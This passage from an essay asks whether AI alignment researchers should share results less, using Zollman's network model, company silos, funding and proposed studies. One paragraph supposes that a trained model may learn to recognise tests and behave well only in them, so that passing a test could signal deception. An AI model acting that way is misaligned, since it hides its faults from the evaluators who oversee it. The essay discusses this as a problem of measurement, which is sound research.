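Now suppose the new method really does halve the rate, and ten researchers try it on 200 tests each. There is still about a 10% chance that at least one of them sees a failure. If one does and they all share their results, everyone whose credence was below about 0.75 will drop the better method at once. In a cycle, only that researcher and her two neighbours would hear about the failure.

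Each researcher would need to run batches of roughly 60,000 tests to make this problem as easy, by the measure of difficulty used earlier, as the ones where Rosenstock and colleagues found no benefit from the cycle. That is feasible when a computer can generate and score the tests, but not when each test takes an expert an afternoon. Nobody has surveyed which kind of comparison is more common in alignment.

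The field as a whole is no longer small, but in the model, size protects a community mainly if its members' starting opinions vary. If 100 fully connected researchers belong to five schools of thought, and everyone in a school starts with the same opinion, the failure rate could rise from about 1% to as much as 23%.

There is little evidence on how independent alignment researchers' opinions are, and it is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which common criticisms of the field included insularity and "not enough independent thought", though the interviewer warns that the sample may not be representative. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *intellectual diversity in ai safety* disagrees, saying that many active safety researchers, perhaps most, know the views of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, but accept only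 parts of them.

### Can researchers tell when an approach has worked?

Alignment researchers, unlike the simulated ones, often don't know whether a trial succeeded. Suppose a new training method cuts the rate at which a model lies in tests from 20% to 5%. Ann counts this as a success. Ben suspects that the method has only taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them. If the fall in lying is equally likely under both explanations, it shouldn't change Ben's mind. Navaie points out more generally that when a system may be hiding its faults, passing a test may itself be a sign of deception.

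Researchers also disagree about what has to be aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that studies of interacting AI agents "use different notions of alignment". None of these studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The paper also argues that a guarantee about one model does not carry over to a group of models. A method could therefore succeed by one researcher's standard and fail by another's, even if no experiment gave a misleading result by chance.

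This kind of disagreement protects unpopular approaches, since no single result will discourage everybody. It also makes it hard for the field to agree on an approach that is better. Changing the number of links would not help, because Ann and Ben can see the same results and still disagree.

### The case for fewer links

One argument for sharing less is that alignment researchers might not have time to correct a mistake. Doctors eventually went back to the bacterial theory of ulcers, but if alignment researchers settle on the wrong approach and companies then use it to build much more capable systems, it may be too late to go back. The Zollman effect is also strongest when failures are rare and tests provide little information, which may be true of the most important alignment problems.

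They can also point to the influence of early fashions and a few trusted people. A forum post, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, argues that four newer groups, including Anthropic and Redwood, differ from MIRI, an older institute, but not much from one another. According to the post, their approaches are all the kind that would interest people like the researcher Paul Christiano. Its writer wants many more uncorrelated approaches and thinks these need not add risk as long as they are theoretical.

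However, similar views among alignment researchers are weak evidence that they agreed too early. Some of them say that people who stay in the field tend to converge because they run into the same obstacles. A community that had agreed for good reasons would look much the same from outside as one that had agreed too early.

A field may keep rewarding similarity among its members because it is convenient. Many alignment researchers and funders have ties to the effective altruism movement. The post *we are incredibly homogenous* claims that the movement's norms and institutions select against diversity, which gives it "short-term efficiency at the expense of long-term epistemic health". This resembles the trade-off Zollman found between speed and reliability, though the post offers a judgement about one community, not a measurement.

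Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have also applied Zollman's work. They propose a small-world network rather than secrecy. In such a network, a few central members connect close-knit groups. They compare a research group to a plant or animal population at the edge of its species' range, which adapts to local conditions more slowly if it keeps interbreeding with the population at the centre. A small group could develop an unfashionable idea without having to keep up with everyone else's discussions.

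Under this plan, most of the groups can be wrong as long as one finds the answer and the others can recognise it. The plan works for a mathematical proof, which anyone with the training can check. It works less well for a training method whose success Ann and Ben judge differently, because the group that found the right answer might not be able to convince anyone else.

Another argument for keeping unpopular approaches alive doesn't depend on luck. Hallgren and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's view that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when someone compares it with an incompatible rival. If he was right, a field that drops the rivals also loses its best way to find faults in the theory it kept. This is a reason to keep rival theories, but a community can do so without limiting who reads what.

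Some people would withhold alignment results for a different reason, which is that the results could speed up AI development. *What just happened?* blames a style of work called "pragmatic alignment" for helping the three leading AI companies make their systems more capable. If that is true, researchers should perhaps keep certain findings from the companies. But the Zollman effect doesn't help identify those findings, because a finding can speed up AI development whether or not the field agrees too early.

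### The case for fuller sharing

Delay does more harm in a field with a deadline. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that moves too fast for journals to keep up, and researchers reluctant to spend time writing papers because they expect human-level AI soon. In Zollman's model, a cycle of ten researchers succeeds about eight percentage points more often than a complete graph but takes far longer. Suppose an AI company will choose a method on a certain date, and a community that has not agreed by then counts as a failure. If the complete graph always finishes in time, the cycle is better only if its chance of missing the date is below about 8%. People who expect advanced AI within a few years will seldom think the risk is that low.

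Fuller sharing would also let researchers check one another's work, which they seem to rarely do. Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for transparency, although nine discussed their limitations. He coded the papers alone. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

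If the pilot is representative, the field is less connected than its open forums suggest, because anyone can read a paper's conclusions but few readers can examine the evidence behind them. This situation is closer to Angere and Olsson's model than to Zollman's. Their remedy was to stop people from repeating claims without new evidence. Cutting links between alignment researchers would leave them with the same unchecked conclusions and fewer people to question them.

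Another reason not to share less is that AI companies have products to defend. This gives them a motive to publish alignment results selectively to make their models look safe, though nobody has shown that they do. If outside researchers shared less with each other, a company's publications would make up a larger share of what each of them sees, as in the models with a biased participant.

The other ways to keep rival approaches under study don't have these drawbacks. A researcher whose funder pays her to keep testing an unpopular approach fills the same role as the last optimist in a cycle network, and everyone can see her results.

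### Do company silos already supply the benefit?

Alignment research may already have separate groups, because companies keep some of their results private. If three companies privately test the same unpopular approach, they are unlikely to all have bad luck with it, so at least one will probably keep working on it.

This separation is only partial, because company researchers read the forums. A discouraging post reaches all three companies at the same time as everyone else, and only each company's own results stay separate. If a company's results later favour the approach, that company can return to it, but the rest of the field can't unless the company reports them. In Wu's simulations of this kind of one-way communication, the secretive group gained and the open group lost.

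Results do eventually pass between companies, through papers and through people who change jobs, but seeing only a selection of them may be worse than seeing none. Suppose that a new safety method is no better than the standard one, and that each test of it has a one in ten chance of showing an improvement by luck. If three companies run seven tests each and publish only the improvements, outsiders have an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, and on average they see about two. If the companies published all 21 results, outsiders could see that two successes is about what chance predicts.

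Companies also share ideas. Anthropic has published a "tasting menu" of open problems that members of its alignment team consider important. It says that it would like to see progress on many of them but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself. Such a list may widen the field by drawing outsiders to neglected problems, or narrow it if too many of them choose problems from the list. In either case, researchers still need the results of past work as well as suggestions for future work.

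More alignment researchers may also be joining the companies. According to Transformer, many researchers believe they need a job in industry to work on the most advanced models, although access varies within companies and some employees have little more access than academics. If this belief draws researchers into industry, fewer will be left outside to repeat the companies' tests.

Keeping results private within each company would provide something like the benefit Zollman describes if the companies released all of their results, including failures, after a limited time. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has promised to do this.

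### Practical options

| Option | Effect on unpopular approaches | Effect on the flow of results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently fewer links | May shield them from discouraging results | Slows it | Also slows corrections |
| Funding rival approaches | Pays somebody to go on testing them | None | The funder has to identify the real rivals |
| Publishing negative results | May hurt them, if the bad results concern them | Increases it | Can discourage everyone at once |
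| Independent first attempts | Gives them a start before opinions settle | Delays it briefly | The variety may not last |

Funding rival approaches is the most direct substitute for a sparse network. But many alignment approaches are not rivals in the sense of Zollman's model. For example, a company can benefit from both a way of training AI systems and a way of monitoring them. Money for exploration should go to approaches that are likely to fail for different reasons, since approaches with different names can share the same weaknesses. A funder could also decide in advance how much evidence it would need to end a grant, so that one bad result, or one influential post about it, would not be enough.

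Publishing negative results corrects a different problem, the one-sided record that seems to have contributed to early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Two of Navaie's proposed principles are that researchers report all results, including null ones, and that they commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. But the researchers in Zollman's model already see every failure, which is how they come to abandon B together. The more completely a field reports its failures, the more it needs somebody with the money to continue after a run of them, so reporting failures and funding continued work are policies that work better together.

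For results that companies can't publish because they are dangerous or commercially sensitive, Navaie proposes graded disclosure. A company would list what it is withholding, explain why, describe how others could get access, and state when it will reconsider. Outsiders who have read two tests and know that 19 others exist will not take those two at face value. Navaie recognises that a company may be at a disadvantage if it is the only one to adopt his rules, so venues, funders or regulators might have to ask all companies to follow them.

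Having people make a first attempt independently would be the least disruptive way to share less. *intellectual diversity in ai safety* suggests letting newcomers work out the subject for themselves, but concedes that the idea is "kind of dumb as presented", since nobody learns mathematics by reinventing it. A milder version would give newcomers an open problem for a few weeks and have them write down an approach before sending them to the standard reading. Experienced researchers could similarly record their own view of a new result before looking at the votes and comments.

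The variety may not last, as it did not among the teams of AI agents that shared a leaderboard. Human researchers may hold on to their ideas for longer, but groups that start separately probably need to stay separate until each has its own results.

### What evidence would decide between them?

The easiest study would collect published comparisons between alignment methods and record the size of each difference and how many tests each team ran. If most comparisons resemble the one between linear probes and sparse autoencoders, the Zollman effect would be too small to matter for them. If many resemble the example of rare failures, the argument for protecting unpopular approaches would be much stronger.

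A more expensive study would retest approaches that the field has dropped. A funder could list the approaches that lost support over five years, choose 20 at random and pay a team to give each a fair trial. If several did much better than their reputations suggested, the field would be giving up on approaches too early. If none did, the share of approaches on the list that were wrongly abandoned would probably be below about 14%. The study should also record how each approach lost support, because only approaches that several groups dropped after reading the same result would count against wide sharing.

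Supporters of fuller sharing also make a testable prediction. If laboratories share too little, they must often be repeating one another's failures without knowing it. An independent body could ask laboratories, in confidence, for lists of their unpublished failed experiments and count how many appear on more than one list.

Training programmes could randomly assign newcomers either to make an independent first attempt or to start with the standard reading, then compare how varied and how good their work is a year later. Independent judges would have to agree beforehand on what counts as good alignment research and rate the work without knowing which group it came from. Ann and Ben might not accept the same judges.
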